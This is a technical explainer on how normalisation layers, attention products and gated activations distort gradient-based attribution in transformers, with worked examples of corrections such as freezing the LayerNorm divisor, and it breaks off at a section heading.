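# How normalisation layers and gated activations distort gradient-based explanations of transformers, and how to correct for them

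## What gradient-based explanations compute, and what a transformer block does

Gradient-based explanations estimate how much each part of a neural network's input, or each component inside the network, contributed to one output. They all start from the gradient, the set of derivatives that measure how fast the output changes when each number in the network changes slightly. Software such as PyTorch computes these derivatives in one backward pass, working from the output back to the input, so the methods can require little computation even for a model with billions of parameters.

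Gradient-based explanations worked well on the image-recognition networks of the 2010s. Transformers, the architecture of most current language models, have been harder to explain this way. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) traced much of the trouble to attention heads and normalisation layers. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) also identified gated activations and other multiplications as causes.

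### Attribution

Suppose a model labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. An attribution method gives each word in a sentence a number, which is positive if the word pushed the model towards its chosen label and negative if it pushed against it. Ali and colleagues ran several methods on a positive sentence from SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences. Most of the methods highlighted "best" and "virtues", as one would hope. A method that uses only the last layer's attention weights also gave prominence to "eastwood", a name, while their corrected gradient method gave it little.

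A gradient-based explanation requires two choices before any calculation. The first is the output to explain, which has to be a single number, f. Usually f is a logit, the raw score that a model computes for a class or a next word before turning scores into probabilities, but it can also be a difference between logits. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) explain why a model preferred one form of a verb to another by using the difference between their logits as f.

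The other choice is what to compare the input with. A word's contribution only makes sense relative to a version of the input in which the word is missing or different. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that all additive attribution methods need such a reference, even when nobody states it.

### Three ways to compute the scores

**Gradient × input** multiplies each input value by the derivative of the output with respect to it:

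R(xᵢ) = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

A language model represents each token (a word or a fragment of one) as a vector, its embedding. The token's score is the sum of input times gradient over the entries of that vector. The method assumes that the slope at the actual input holds all the way back to zero. This is true for f = 3x₁ + 2x₂, where the scores add up exactly to the output, but not for f = x₁x₂. At the point (1, 1), both inputs of the second function score 1, so the scores add up to 2 although the output is 1. If zero is an unnatural reference, one can choose another input x′ and replace xᵢ in the product with (xᵢ − x′ᵢ).

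**Integrated gradients** replaces the slope at one point with the average slope along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In exact arithmetic, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). In practice, one approximates the integral with a sum, which requires a backward pass for every step; Mehri and colleagues used 50 steps. This method assumes that the baseline fairly represents the absence of input, and that the gradients at the blends between baseline and input are meaningful.

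The attributions depend heavily on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey work through the same f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1). With baseline (0, 0), the inputs receive ½ each. With baseline (1, 0), they receive 0 and 1, because only the second input changes between the baseline and (1, 1). Both results are correct, since they explain the change in f from different starting points.

**Layer-wise relevance propagation**, or LRP, starts from the output and hands its value back through the network one layer at a time. The share that reaches a unit is that unit's relevance. For a linear layer zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ, the rule that Arras and colleagues give is

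Rᵢ = Σⱼ [xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ))] · Rⱼ

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose three inputs contribute 8, 4 and −2 to a unit whose value is therefore 10, and the unit holds relevance 5. The inputs then receive 4, 2 and −1. For an activation function applied to one number at a time, the usual rule passes the relevance through unchanged. LRP assumes that a unit deserves credit in proportion to what it added in the forward computation. It also needs a rule for every kind of layer, and for non-linear layers somebody has to choose that rule.

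### Conservation, and gradient × input as an LRP rule

Relevance is conserved in a layer when the amount entering from above equals the amount leaving below:

Σᵢ R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ R(yⱼ)

Here the xᵢ are the layer's inputs and the yⱼ its outputs. If every layer conserves relevance, the input scores add up to the model's output, which many papers call completeness. (For integrated gradients, they add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline.) However, the constants bⱼ in linear layers, known as biases, absorb some relevance, so with LRP the total matches the logit exactly only if all the biases are zero. Arras and colleagues suggest setting them to zero to check one's code. FullGrad accounts for the biases by treating them as inputs with their own scores.

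Gradient × input looks like a different sort of method from LRP, but it has the same form. Ali and colleagues show this in three steps. The chain rule relates the gradients on either side of a layer:

∂f/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ (∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ) · (∂f/∂yⱼ)

By definition R(yⱼ) = yⱼ · ∂f/∂yⱼ, so R(yⱼ)/yⱼ can take the place of ∂f/∂yⱼ. Multiplying both sides by xᵢ then gives

R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ (∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ) · (xᵢ/yⱼ) · R(yⱼ)

with 0/0 counted as 0. This is a rule for passing relevance from a layer's outputs to its inputs. In a linear layer ∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ is just the weight wᵢⱼ, and the rule coincides with the LRP rule above once ε is zero. The two methods can therefore part company only at the non-linear layers.

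The rewriting lets one check gradient × input one layer at a time, by comparing the total relevance on the two sides of each layer. Where the totals differ, one can swap in a better rule for that layer and leave the rest of the backward pass unchanged. For the whole model, Mehri and colleagues measure the completeness error, which is the gap between the output and the sum of the scores. A lower error is better, and zero means perfect conservation.

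### One transformer block

A transformer keeps one vector for each token position, called the residual stream (h in the table), and updates it block by block. Each block adds to this vector twice, once from attention, which moves information between positions, and once from a feed-forward layer, which works on each position separately. The table follows the design that *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes for recent language models such as Llama. The last column marks every operation that is not a fixed linear map.

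| Step | Computation | Non-linear operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Normalise (RMSNorm) | xᵢ = γᵢhᵢ / r, where r = √(mean of all hⱼ² + ε) | **division** by r |
| 2. Project | q = xWq, k = xWk, v = xWv | none |
| 3. Score | aₜₛ = qₜ · kₛ / √dₕ | **product** of query and key |
| 4. Weight | pₜₛ = exp(aₜₛ) / Σᵤ exp(aₜᵤ) | **softmax** |
| 5. Mix | oₜ = Σₛ pₜₛvₛ | **product** of weight and value |
| 6. Add | new h = h + (outputs of all heads, joined) · Wo | none |
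| 7. Normalise | as in step 1, applied to the new h | **division** by r |
| 8. Feed forward (SwiGLU) | m = (SiLU(xWg) ⊙ xWu) · Wd | **SiLU**, and **product** of the two branches |
| 9. Add | new h = h + m | none |

The W's are matrices of learned weights, γ is a learned scale, and ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. RMSNorm divides the vector by its root mean square, which brings it to a standard size. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 and most vision transformers use, first subtracts the mean of the entries and then divides by their standard deviation; it usually adds a learned shift as well. Subtracting a mean is linear, so the division is the nonlinear step in both. Some older models, such as BERT, normalise after each addition instead of before attention and the feed-forward layer.

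Steps 2 to 5 describe one attention head, and a block runs many heads in parallel. The attention score aₜₛ measures how well the query from position t matches the key from position s, and dₕ is the dimension of both vectors. The softmax turns the scores into positive attention weights that sum to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of the value vectors. In a model that generates text, s ranges only over position t and earlier positions. Recent models also rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, but this rotation is linear, so it adds nothing to the last column.

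SwiGLU sends its input through two projections, Wg (the gate) and Wu (up). It applies SiLU(z) = z · sigmoid(z) to the gate projection, multiplies the result by the up projection, and projects the product back down with Wd. The sigmoid always lies between 0 and 1, and it acts as a gate within SiLU, which is itself a product of z and a function of z. GELU, the activation in GPT-2, has the same form with the cumulative normal distribution as its gate, but older feed-forward layers like GPT-2's have no second branch.

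After the last block, the model normalises once more and multiplies by a final matrix to get the logits. The same vector x reaches the head's output by three routes (query, key and value) and the feed-forward product by two. The backward pass returns credit along all of these routes.

### Patching: attribution for components inside the model

The same questions arise about an attention head or a neuron, and here researchers can intervene directly. For example, given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a competent model answers "Mary". In activation patching, researchers run the model on a second prompt, such as one with other names, and record the activation a′ of some component. They then rerun the model on the first prompt with a′ in place of the component's own activation a, and measure how much a chosen metric M changes. M is often the logit of the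 right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) call this procedure an interchange intervention in *Matryoshka attribution*.

The result is a measured effect rather than an estimate, but each component costs another run of the model. A large model may have billions of components, as Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, observe. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient:

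change in M ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

This takes two forward passes, one per prompt, and one backward pass. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applies the formula to edges, the connections between components. Apart from the sign, the formula is gradient × input with the second prompt as the reference, and errors in the backward pass affect it too.

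It also assumes that M changes linearly between a and a′. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) attributes most of the resulting error to curvature (a quadratic term). A few components can account for most of the error. In a test on GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found 80% of it in four components.

### Tests of faithfulness

Conservation only constrains the sum of the scores, so a method that split the output equally among all the words would satisfy it without explaining anything. Researchers therefore also test faithfulness, which is how well the scores predict the effect of removing or changing inputs or components. Most of these tests rank the words, image patches or components by score, then remove or restore them in that order.

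| Test | Procedure | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion curve | remove the highest-scored parts first; area under the model's performance | low |
| Activation curve | start from a blank input and restore the highest-scored parts first; area under the correct class's probability | high |
| Pruning error | remove the parts with the smallest absolute scores first; squared change in the logits | low |
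| Comprehensiveness | remove the highest-scored parts first; average drop in the output | high |
| Sufficiency | remove the lowest-scored parts first; average drop in the output | low |
| Disruption | blank out the top-scored tokens; remaining probability of the right answer | low |
| Recovery | blank out everything except the top-scored tokens; remaining probability of the right answer | high |

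Comprehensiveness and disruption both remove the most important tokens. Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's score drops, so higher is better, while disruption measures the score that remains, so lower is better. Mehri and colleagues report their deletion results as 100 minus the area under the curve, so higher is better in their tables.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) defines comprehensiveness and sufficiency as the average drop in output over every possible number of removed tokens, divided by the original output. Comprehensiveness removes tokens from the top of the ranking, and sufficiency removes them from the bottom. Suppose a four-token input has an output of 1.0. If removing tokens from the top leaves outputs of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the drops are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0, and comprehensiveness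 is about 0.78. If removing them from the bottom leaves 1.0, 0.95, 0.9 and 0, the drops are 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 1.0, and sufficiency is about 0.29.

"Remove" means different things in different papers. Ali and colleagues replace words with an "unknown" token, Edin and colleagues with the embedding of a space, and Jantsch and colleagues with a vector of zeros. Raw scores are therefore rarely comparable across papers.

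For components, Edin and colleagues use two measures from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public set of tasks for finding the components behind a behaviour. Both keep only the top-scored share of the model's edges, replace the rest with activations from another prompt, and measure the fraction of the full model's logit difference that remains. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of this fraction as the share of edges kept grows from 0.1% to 100%, so higher is better. A random ranking gets about 0.27 on average. CPR can exceed 1 because leaving out components that work against the right answer can raise the logit difference above the full model's. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the same kind of curve and 1, so lower is better.

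Leave-one-out skips the ranking. It removes a single part of the input and records how much the log-probability of the model's response falls:

sᵢ = log p(response | whole input) − log p(response | input without part i)

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) explains that a larger sᵢ means a more important part. The values can serve as a standard for judging a method that needs less computation, where a higher correlation with them is better. Computing them directly takes n model evaluations for a prompt of n tokens. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) aim to reduce this number by estimating all n values from fewer runs.

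## Testing which operations lose or duplicate relevance

The layer-by-layer check that Ali and colleagues apply to gradient × input also works for a single operation. It compares the total gradient × input over everything that enters the operation with the same total over everything that leaves it. If the input total is smaller, the backward pass has lost some relevance, and if it is larger, some relevance has been counted more than once.

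The comparison has to include every input to the operation, such as both factors of a product or every token position that an attention head reads. Where a skip connection carries the residual stream directly past a block, the gradient on the residual stream combines what came back through the block with what came back through the skip connection. Only the part that came through the operation being tested should count.

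### Predicting the result from scaling

For many operations, one can predict the result without running the model. A function is homogeneous of degree k if multiplying all its inputs by a positive number c multiplies its output by cᵏ:

f(cx) = cᵏ · f(x)

Differentiating both sides with respect to c, and then setting c to 1, gives Euler's theorem:

Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ = k · f(x)

The left side is the sum of gradient × input, so this sum equals the output multiplied by the degree k. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) notes that the theorem also covers networks that use ReLU, the activation that replaces negative numbers with zero, even though ReLU has no derivative at zero.

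The same factor appears when the operation sits deep inside a model. If every output yⱼ of the operation has degree k in its inputs, the chain rule gives

Σᵢ R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ (Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ) · ∂f/∂yⱼ = k · Σⱼ R(yⱼ)

This factor does not depend on the rest of the network, so one can test an operation in isolation, using any upstream gradient.

| Operation | Effect of doubling the input | Degree | Total on the input side |
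|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map without bias; ReLU | output doubles | 1 | same as on the output side |
| Product of two linear maps | output quadruples | 2 | twice as much |
| Linear map divided by another linear map, or by a norm | output stays the same | 0 | zero |
| SiLU, GELU, softmax | no fixed factor | none | depends on the input |

RMSNorm belongs in the third row if one ignores the constant ε. Doubling the residual stream also doubles its root mean square, so the normalised vector does not change. A small step in the direction of the input therefore does not change the output, and the scores of the input's entries sum to zero. SiLU has no degree, but one can still calculate its ratio at a given point. At x = 1, the output is about 0.731 and gradient × input is about 0.928, which is 27% more than the output.

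Edin and colleagues give a small example of double counting. A query and a key both depend on the same input X = 3, with weights W_Q = 4 and W_K = 5. The query is then 12, the key is 15, and their product is 180. Setting X to zero would remove all 180. The gradient, by the product rule, is

W_Q · K + Q · W_K = 4 · 15 + 12 · 5 = 120

and multiplying by the change in X gives an estimate of 3 · 120 = 360. The term 4 · 15 measures the effect of X through the query while the key stays at 15, and this already accounts for the whole 180. The term 12 · 5 does the same through the key. The estimate adds the two effects together, although the product can only disappear once.

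The factor is exactly two only because the comparison is with zero. If X is 2 in the other prompt instead, the product falls from 180 to 80, a change of 100, while the gradient estimate is 120. Halving the gradient, the usual remedy, is exactly right for the comparison with zero but would give only 60 here.

A constant factor would do little harm by itself, since doubling every score leaves the ranking of the tokens unchanged. But a transformer adds together branches with different factors. In the block described above, the skip connection passes relevance back with a factor of one. The attention and feed-forward branches both begin with a normalisation layer, so the relevance they pass back sums to zero after that layer, even if products inside the branch duplicated it first. The scores therefore depend partly on the route by which a token influenced the output, as well as on the size of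 its influence.

### FullGrad-completeness

Most image networks, and many transformers, have biases in their linear layers. A linear map with a bias has no degree, because doubling x does not double wx + b. FullGrad solves this for ReLU networks by scoring the biases as well. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) proves that the gradient × input scores of the inputs and biases add up exactly to the output.

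Mehri and colleagues turn this into a property that any function can have or lack. A function f is FullGrad-complete if, for every x,

f(x) = Jₓf · x + Σᵢ J_bᵢf · bᵢ

Here Jₓf is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, and J_bᵢf is the same for the bias bᵢ. In Euler's terms, the function has degree 1 once the biases scale along with the inputs. Three theorems then make it possible to judge a large network from its parts:

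- **Locally affine functions** are FullGrad-complete. A function is locally affine if, close to any given point, it has the form Wx + b for some fixed W and b. The Jacobian there is W, so the formula simply returns Wx + b.
- **Compositions** of FullGrad-complete functions are FullGrad-complete. The formula for the outer function contains the output of the inner one, and one can replace that output with the inner function's own formula.
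- **Sums** of FullGrad-complete functions are FullGrad-complete, as one sees by adding their formulas. This covers skip connections, which compute x + f(x).

Together these explain why a convolutional image network with ReLU passes the test. Its convolutions, average pooling and final linear layers are affine. ReLU either passes its input through or blocks it, so it is locally affine everywhere except at zero. The only exceptions are inputs that lie exactly on a boundary between two linear regions.

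Such networks also normalise, but they use BatchNorm, which after training divides by a fixed standard deviation stored from the training data and is therefore an affine map. Of the two layers, only LayerNorm loses relevance, because it calculates its standard deviation from the current input, which makes the divisor a function of x.

Mehri and colleagues also prove results about the operations that transformers add. If f₁ and f₂ are FullGrad-complete, the scores for their element-wise product add up to twice the output f, while the scores for their quotient add up to exactly zero because the numerator contributes f and the denominator contributes −f. This extends the pattern from Euler's theorem to layers with biases. The ε in LayerNorm's denominator means the quotient result does not strictly apply to it, but a separate proof shows that LayerNorm's total tends to zero as ε does.

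Mehri and colleagues argue that FullGrad-completeness explains why gradient methods succeed on older image networks. This is plausible, but the guarantee only applies if one counts the biases.

### What biases do to the total

For a network with a single unit, f(x) = ReLU(2x + 1), the output at x = 3 is 7. Gradient × input gives x a score of 6, and the bias accounts for the remaining 1. In this case the omission is small, but Srinivas and Fleuret discuss a function where the biases take everything:

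f(x) = a − ReLU(b − x), with a = b = 1

At x = 2, the ReLU outputs zero and the function is flat, so x scores 0 although the output is 1. FullGrad assigns the full 1 to a, so the scores now add up to the output, but a user who wanted to know about x learns only that small changes to x don't change the output.

Srinivas and Fleuret count the stored averages in BatchNorm as implicit biases, and found that in practical networks these are often much larger than the explicit ones. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, instead built networks without any biases, which makes the network homogeneous of degree 1 and gradient × input complete by itself. They describe the loss of accuracy in two application areas as surprisingly minor. Only people who train their own models can do this, and in a transformer the products and divisions would remain.

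Srinivas and Fleuret suggest extending FullGrad to smooth activations by treating whatever the gradient does not account for as another implicit bias. SiLU at x = 1 would then have a bias of about −0.197, which brings the gradient-times-input value of 0.928 down to the actual output of 0.731. Adding a bias in this way can make any total match the output. The product in the example from Edin and colleagues would receive a bias of −180, and a normalisation layer (with ε negligible) would receive its entire output as a bias. But these biases are not attributed to any token, so for transformers this only relabels the error.

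### Integrated gradients with a fixed number of steps

In theory, integrated gradients need none of these repairs, because by the fundamental theorem of calculus the exact integral gives the correct total for products and quotients too. Hesse and colleagues show that, for a homogeneous function of degree k ≥ 1 and a zero baseline, integrated gradients equal gradient × input divided by k. The product above has degree 2, so dividing by k turns 360 into the correct 180. The gradient of the product grows steadily from zero along the path, so its average is half of its final value.

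Their result excludes functions of degree 0, such as normalisation. RMSNorm outputs zero when its input is zero, but a vector of almost full size as soon as the input is slightly larger. Nearly all of the change happens in a very short stretch at the start of the path, so sampling the path at a fixed number of points mostly misses it. Mehri and colleagues prove that for LayerNorm with a zero baseline and any fixed number of steps, the total attribution tends to zero as ε does, because gradient × input totals zero at every sampled point.

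Suppose the input to an RMSNorm layer has a root mean square of 1 and ε is 0.00001, a common setting. The scores add up to about 3% of the correct total with 50 steps, and still only about 84% with 1,000. These figures, like the proof, assume sampling at the end of each step, which leaves out the baseline. Sampling at the start of each step would include the baseline, where the slope is very steep, and 50 steps would then give more than six times the correct total. For a given ε, enough steps will always solve the problem, but a smaller ε requires more of them.

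The individual scores do not improve much either. If an output depends on x only through its normalised version, and ε is negligible, the gradient at a blend αx is 1/α times the gradient at x. Using fifty steps then multiplies all the ordinary gradient × input scores by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/50, or about 4.5, so the ranking stays the same despite requiring fifty times as many gradient computations.

Skip connections make a whole transformer more complicated than this, but the problem does appear in practice. Mehri and colleagues found that 50-step integrated gradients missed the correct total in all seven of the vision models they measured. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) tested faithfulness by blanking out the highest-scored tokens and measuring how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. It compared 20-point integrated gradients with gradient × input on six language models and two datasets.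 Integrated gradients did clearly better in one of the twelve combinations and clearly worse in six, and the two methods were within 0.01 of each other in the other five. The comparison does not separate sampling error from other possible causes, such as an unsuitable baseline.

Crediting each step with the actual change in output, instead of estimating that change from the gradient, removes the sampling error. *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) does this to divide a predicted token's probability among a model's layers, and the parts add up exactly with any number of steps. However, the method only measures what the final normalisation and output matrix could extract from each layer, so it leaves out any effect that passes through later blocks. When scoring individual inputs, measuring and reporting the error is more practical. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) does so for each sample and does not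 rescale the scores to match the expected total. Rescaling would hide the error without changing the ranking.

### What a correct total leaves open

The relevance scores for a whole model can add up to the correct total by accident, because errors in separate operations can cancel. For example, take f = x₁/x₂ + x₃x₄ at the point (10, 2, 1, 5), where the quotient and the product are both 5 and the output is 10. Gradient × input gives scores of 5, −5, 5 and 5, which also add up to 10. But the quotient's inputs receive a total of 0 instead of 5, and the product's inputs receive 10 instead of 5. Testing the quotient and the product separately exposes both errors.

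Testing each operation separately still cannot show that it divides relevance sensibly among its inputs. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) describes a family of path methods that all produce the same total, because they split each small change in the output by weights that sum to one. If two inputs change by the same small amount and their gradients are 3 and 1, integrated gradients give them 75% and 25% of the change. A variant that uses squared gradients gives them 90% and 10%. The paper's proposed method has a temperature setting, and the split approaches 50% each as the temperature rises.

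Srinivas and Fleuret give an example in which the total is right and the shares are still open to dispute. Their function equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give these scores:

| Input | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 | 16 |

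At all three points the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂, yet x₂ gets the higher score at (1.5, 1.5). Srinivas and Fleuret consider this counter-intuitive, though one could reply that the scores describe the whole path from zero to the input, and that x₂ contributed more along the early part of it. Srinivas and Fleuret prove more generally that, for piecewise-linear functions, no method that scores only the inputs can always account for the full output while depending only on the linear formula that applies around the input.

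Choosing between such splits also requires a test of faithfulness. Nguyen likewise says that the completeness checks for IG-Lens confirm that the code computes the intended quantity, but that finding out whether the quantity is meaningful requires disabling the layers it picks out and checking whether the prediction gets worse.

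## Correcting for LayerNorm and RMSNorm

By the scaling argument, LayerNorm and RMSNorm lose almost all of the relevance that reaches them from the layers above. The usual correction is to freeze the divisor, treating it as a constant in the backward pass. This restores the missing relevance, but it ignores the fact that changing one part of a vector changes how strongly the layer scales the rest.

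### How much relevance survives

Ali and colleagues calculate exactly how much relevance gets through a LayerNorm. They leave out the learned scale and shift, and split the rest of the layer into two steps. The first step subtracts the mean, giving x̃ᵢ = xᵢ − mean(x). Doubling the input doubles x̃, so by Euler's theorem this step conserves relevance. The second step divides by s:

yⱼ = x̃ⱼ / s, where s = √(ε + Var) and Var = (1/N) · Σᵢ x̃ᵢ²

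N is the number of entries in the vector at one position. (Ali and colleagues describe it as the number of tokens, but the algebra is the same.) The derivative of the second step is

∂yⱼ/∂x̃ᵢ = δᵢⱼ/s − x̃ᵢx̃ⱼ / (N · s³)

where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. The first term is the effect of an entry on its own output while s stays fixed. The second term is the effect that the entry has on every output by changing s. Multiplying by x̃ᵢ and adding up over i gives

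Σᵢ x̃ᵢ · ∂yⱼ/∂x̃ᵢ = yⱼ − yⱼ · Var/(ε + Var)

Every output shrinks by the same factor, so for the layer as a whole

Σᵢ R(xᵢ) = (1 − Var/(ε + Var)) · Σⱼ R(yⱼ)

The factor in brackets equals ε/(ε + Var). If the variance is 1 and ε is 0.00001, about 1/100,000 of the relevance remains. Half would remain if the variance were equal to ε. The same formula holds for RMSNorm, with the mean square in place of the variance.

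LayerNorm and RMSNorm process each position separately, so every token's score is close to zero below an uncorrected normalisation layer, however important the token is.

### A worked example

Suppose an RMSNorm layer without ε or a learned scale receives the vector (3, 4). The vector's root mean square is r = √12.5 ≈ 3.536, so the output is (0.849, 1.131). The table gives three explanations of the first output, y₁ = x₁/r.

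| Method | x₁ = 3 | x₂ = 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.543 | −0.543 | 0 |
| Gradient × input with r frozen | 0.849 | 0 | 0.849 |
| Set each input to zero in turn and measure the drop in y₁ | 0.849 | −0.566 | 0.283 |

The ordinary gradient understates the contribution of x₁. Setting x₁ to zero would remove the whole output of 0.849, but the gradient-based attribution is 0.305 lower because x₁ also contributes to r. Freezing r gives the correct attribution of 0.849.

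For x₂, the ordinary gradient is more accurate. This input affects y₁ only through r, and removing it lowers r to 2.121 and raises y₁ to 1.414. Gradient × input gives −0.543, close to the measured effect of −0.566, while the frozen version gives zero.

Scores can sum to the correct total even if the score for x₂ is not zero. Shapley values, which average the effect of adding each input over every possible order of the inputs, are 1.131 for x₁ and −0.283 for x₂. They also sum to 0.849 if the output for an all-zero input counts as zero. Computing them takes many evaluations of the model, whereas freezing takes one backward pass.

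### The loss over a whole model

If Fₗ is an attention or feed-forward layer in a pre-norm model, one that normalises before each such layer, then

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + Fₗ(LN(xₗ))

Let gₗ be the gradient of the model's output with respect to xₗ, so that the relevance of xₗ is xₗ · gₗ. The part of gₗ that came back along the skip connection is simply gₗ₊₁. The part that came back through Fₗ and the normalisation gives zero when multiplied by xₗ, if one ignores ε. What remains is

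R(xₗ) = xₗ · gₗ₊₁ = (xₗ₊₁ − Fₗ) · gₗ₊₁ = R(xₗ₊₁) − R(Fₗ)

The layer's output held relevance R(Fₗ), which the backward pass should have handed down to the layer's inputs. Instead, it is gone.

The model also normalises once more before computing the logits, so the relevance of the last residual vector is itself zero. Applying the equation layer by layer down to the embeddings x₀ then gives

R(x₀) = −Σₗ R(Fₗ)

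This holds at every position. Without the correction, a token's score is the negative of the relevance of everything the model's layers added at that position. In a model with a single attention layer and no feed-forward layer, every token before the last would score zero, even if it determined the prediction, because no later computation uses what the layer adds at the earlier positions.

Scaling the embeddings shows why the sign is negative. Enlarging them by 1% does not change what the first layer adds, because that layer receives a normalised copy. The raw embeddings therefore make up a larger share of the final vector, which leaves a smaller share for what the layers computed. If those computations raised the chosen output, the output falls.

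Suppose the embedding is (3, 4), the vector from the earlier example, and a single layer adds (1, −1) to it. The final vector is then (4, 3), and the model outputs its first entry after RMSNorm, which is 1.131. Gradient × input gives 0.238 to the layer's output and −0.238 to the embedding. With the divisors frozen, the layer's output gets 0.283 and the embedding gets 0.849 along the skip connection. If the layer then passes all of its 0.283 down to the embedding, the embedding's total is 1.131, equal to the output.

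Ali and colleagues plotted the sum of the scores against the model's output for each example, using two trained models, one for SST-2 film reviews and one for MNIST handwritten digits. With their corrections, the sums followed the output closely, and they attribute the remaining gaps to biases. Ordinary gradient × input did much worse, and on MNIST its sums were almost anticorrelated with the output.

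Ali and colleagues call this surprising but do not explain it. The minus sign derived above may be the reason, since the MNIST model is a Graphormer, a graph transformer that also normalises before each layer. But their corrected version changes both the attention heads and LayerNorm, so the plots do not show how much each change contributed.

BERT and other models that normalise after each addition apply the normalisation to the residual stream itself, so no skip connection bypasses it. BERT also normalises its embeddings before the first block. Multiplying the full embedding vectors from before that normalisation by their gradients gives every token a score close to zero.

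### Freezing the divisor

The correction that Ali and colleagues propose takes one line of PyTorch:

`y = (x - x.mean(-1, keepdim=True)) / (x.var(-1, keepdim=True, unbiased=False) + eps).sqrt().detach()`

The call to `detach()` returns the same number but stops the software from differentiating through it. The model's output therefore does not change. In the backward pass, the layer behaves like a linear map that subtracts the mean and multiplies by the constant 1/s, and gradient × input is equivalent to the LRP rule for linear layers. Ali and colleagues call the result the LN-rule:

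R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ [xᵢ(δᵢⱼ − 1/N) / Σₖ xₖ(δₖⱼ − 1/N)] · R(yⱼ)

The constant 1/s appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. Summing over i shows that the rule conserves relevance. The rule needs no separate code, since the modified line produces the same scores.

The correction also makes the calculation slightly faster, because the backward pass has less to differentiate. On SST-2, Ali and colleagues measured an average of 0.017 seconds per explanation for ordinary gradient × input, 0.014 with their correction for attention, and 0.012 with LayerNorm frozen too.

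Mehri and colleagues derive the same formula differently. They treat division as multiplication by the divisor's reciprocal, and prove that the result is FullGrad-complete if the reciprocal is frozen and the numerator is FullGrad-complete. LayerNorm's numerator, x minus its mean, meets this condition because it is linear in x.

The output being explained can also contain a norm. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) explains the similarity between an image and a caption as computed by CLIP, a model that compares images with text. This similarity is a cosine, the dot product of two vectors divided by their lengths. With ordinary gradients, its relevance would sum to zero before reaching the model, so *HiLRP* freezes that divisor as well.

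### The mean, the scale and the shift

AttnLRP, a version of LRP that Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, uses an identity rule for normalisation. Each input entry receives the relevance of the output entry in the same place:

R(xᵢ) = R(yᵢ)

For RMSNorm, the identity rule gives the same scores as freezing the divisor. For LayerNorm, the two methods still agree if the identity rule covers only the division and the subtraction of the mean counts as a separate linear step. Arras and colleagues accordingly list both methods as treating normalisation as linear, and Nishankar and colleagues use the name "identity rule" for freezing the divisor. But if the rule copies relevance across the whole layer, including the subtraction, individual entries get different scores than they do with a frozen divisor.

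For the input (3, 4, 8), LayerNorm computes a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.160, so the first output is (3 − 5)/2.160 ≈ −0.926.

| Method | x₁ = 3 | x₂ = 4 | x₃ = 8 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisor frozen | 0.926 | −0.617 | −1.234 | −0.926 |
| Relevance copied across the whole layer | −0.926 | 0 | 0 | −0.926 |
| Divisor and mean frozen | 1.389 | 0 | 0 | 1.389 |

The first two methods give the correct total but assign x₁ opposite signs. Suppose a component had added 1 to every entry of this vector. LayerNorm removes any such constant, so deleting the component would not change the output. Freezing the divisor gives the component a score of zero, because its three contributions (0.309, −0.154 and −0.154) cancel apart from rounding. Copying the relevance across gives it a third of x₁'s score, or −0.309, even though it had no effect. Leaving the mean in the backward pass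 is therefore better for scoring components that write to the residual stream.

The last row shows why one should not freeze the mean along with the divisor. Subtracting the mean already conserved relevance, but freezing the mean turns it into a bias that absorbs −2.315. Nishankar and colleagues tried something similar on MobileViT-v2, an image model with a layer that normalises over the entire image. Freezing the mean made the explanations worse at locating objects and did not improve conservation, so they dropped it.

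The learned scale γ causes no difficulty because multiplying by a fixed number is linear, but an output entry with a large scale has more influence on later layers and receives more relevance from them. The learned shift in LayerNorm acts like any other bias and absorbs some relevance. Arras and colleagues include both the scale and the shift in their version of the LN-rule, which they also use for RMSNorm.

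### Including only one of two LayerNorms

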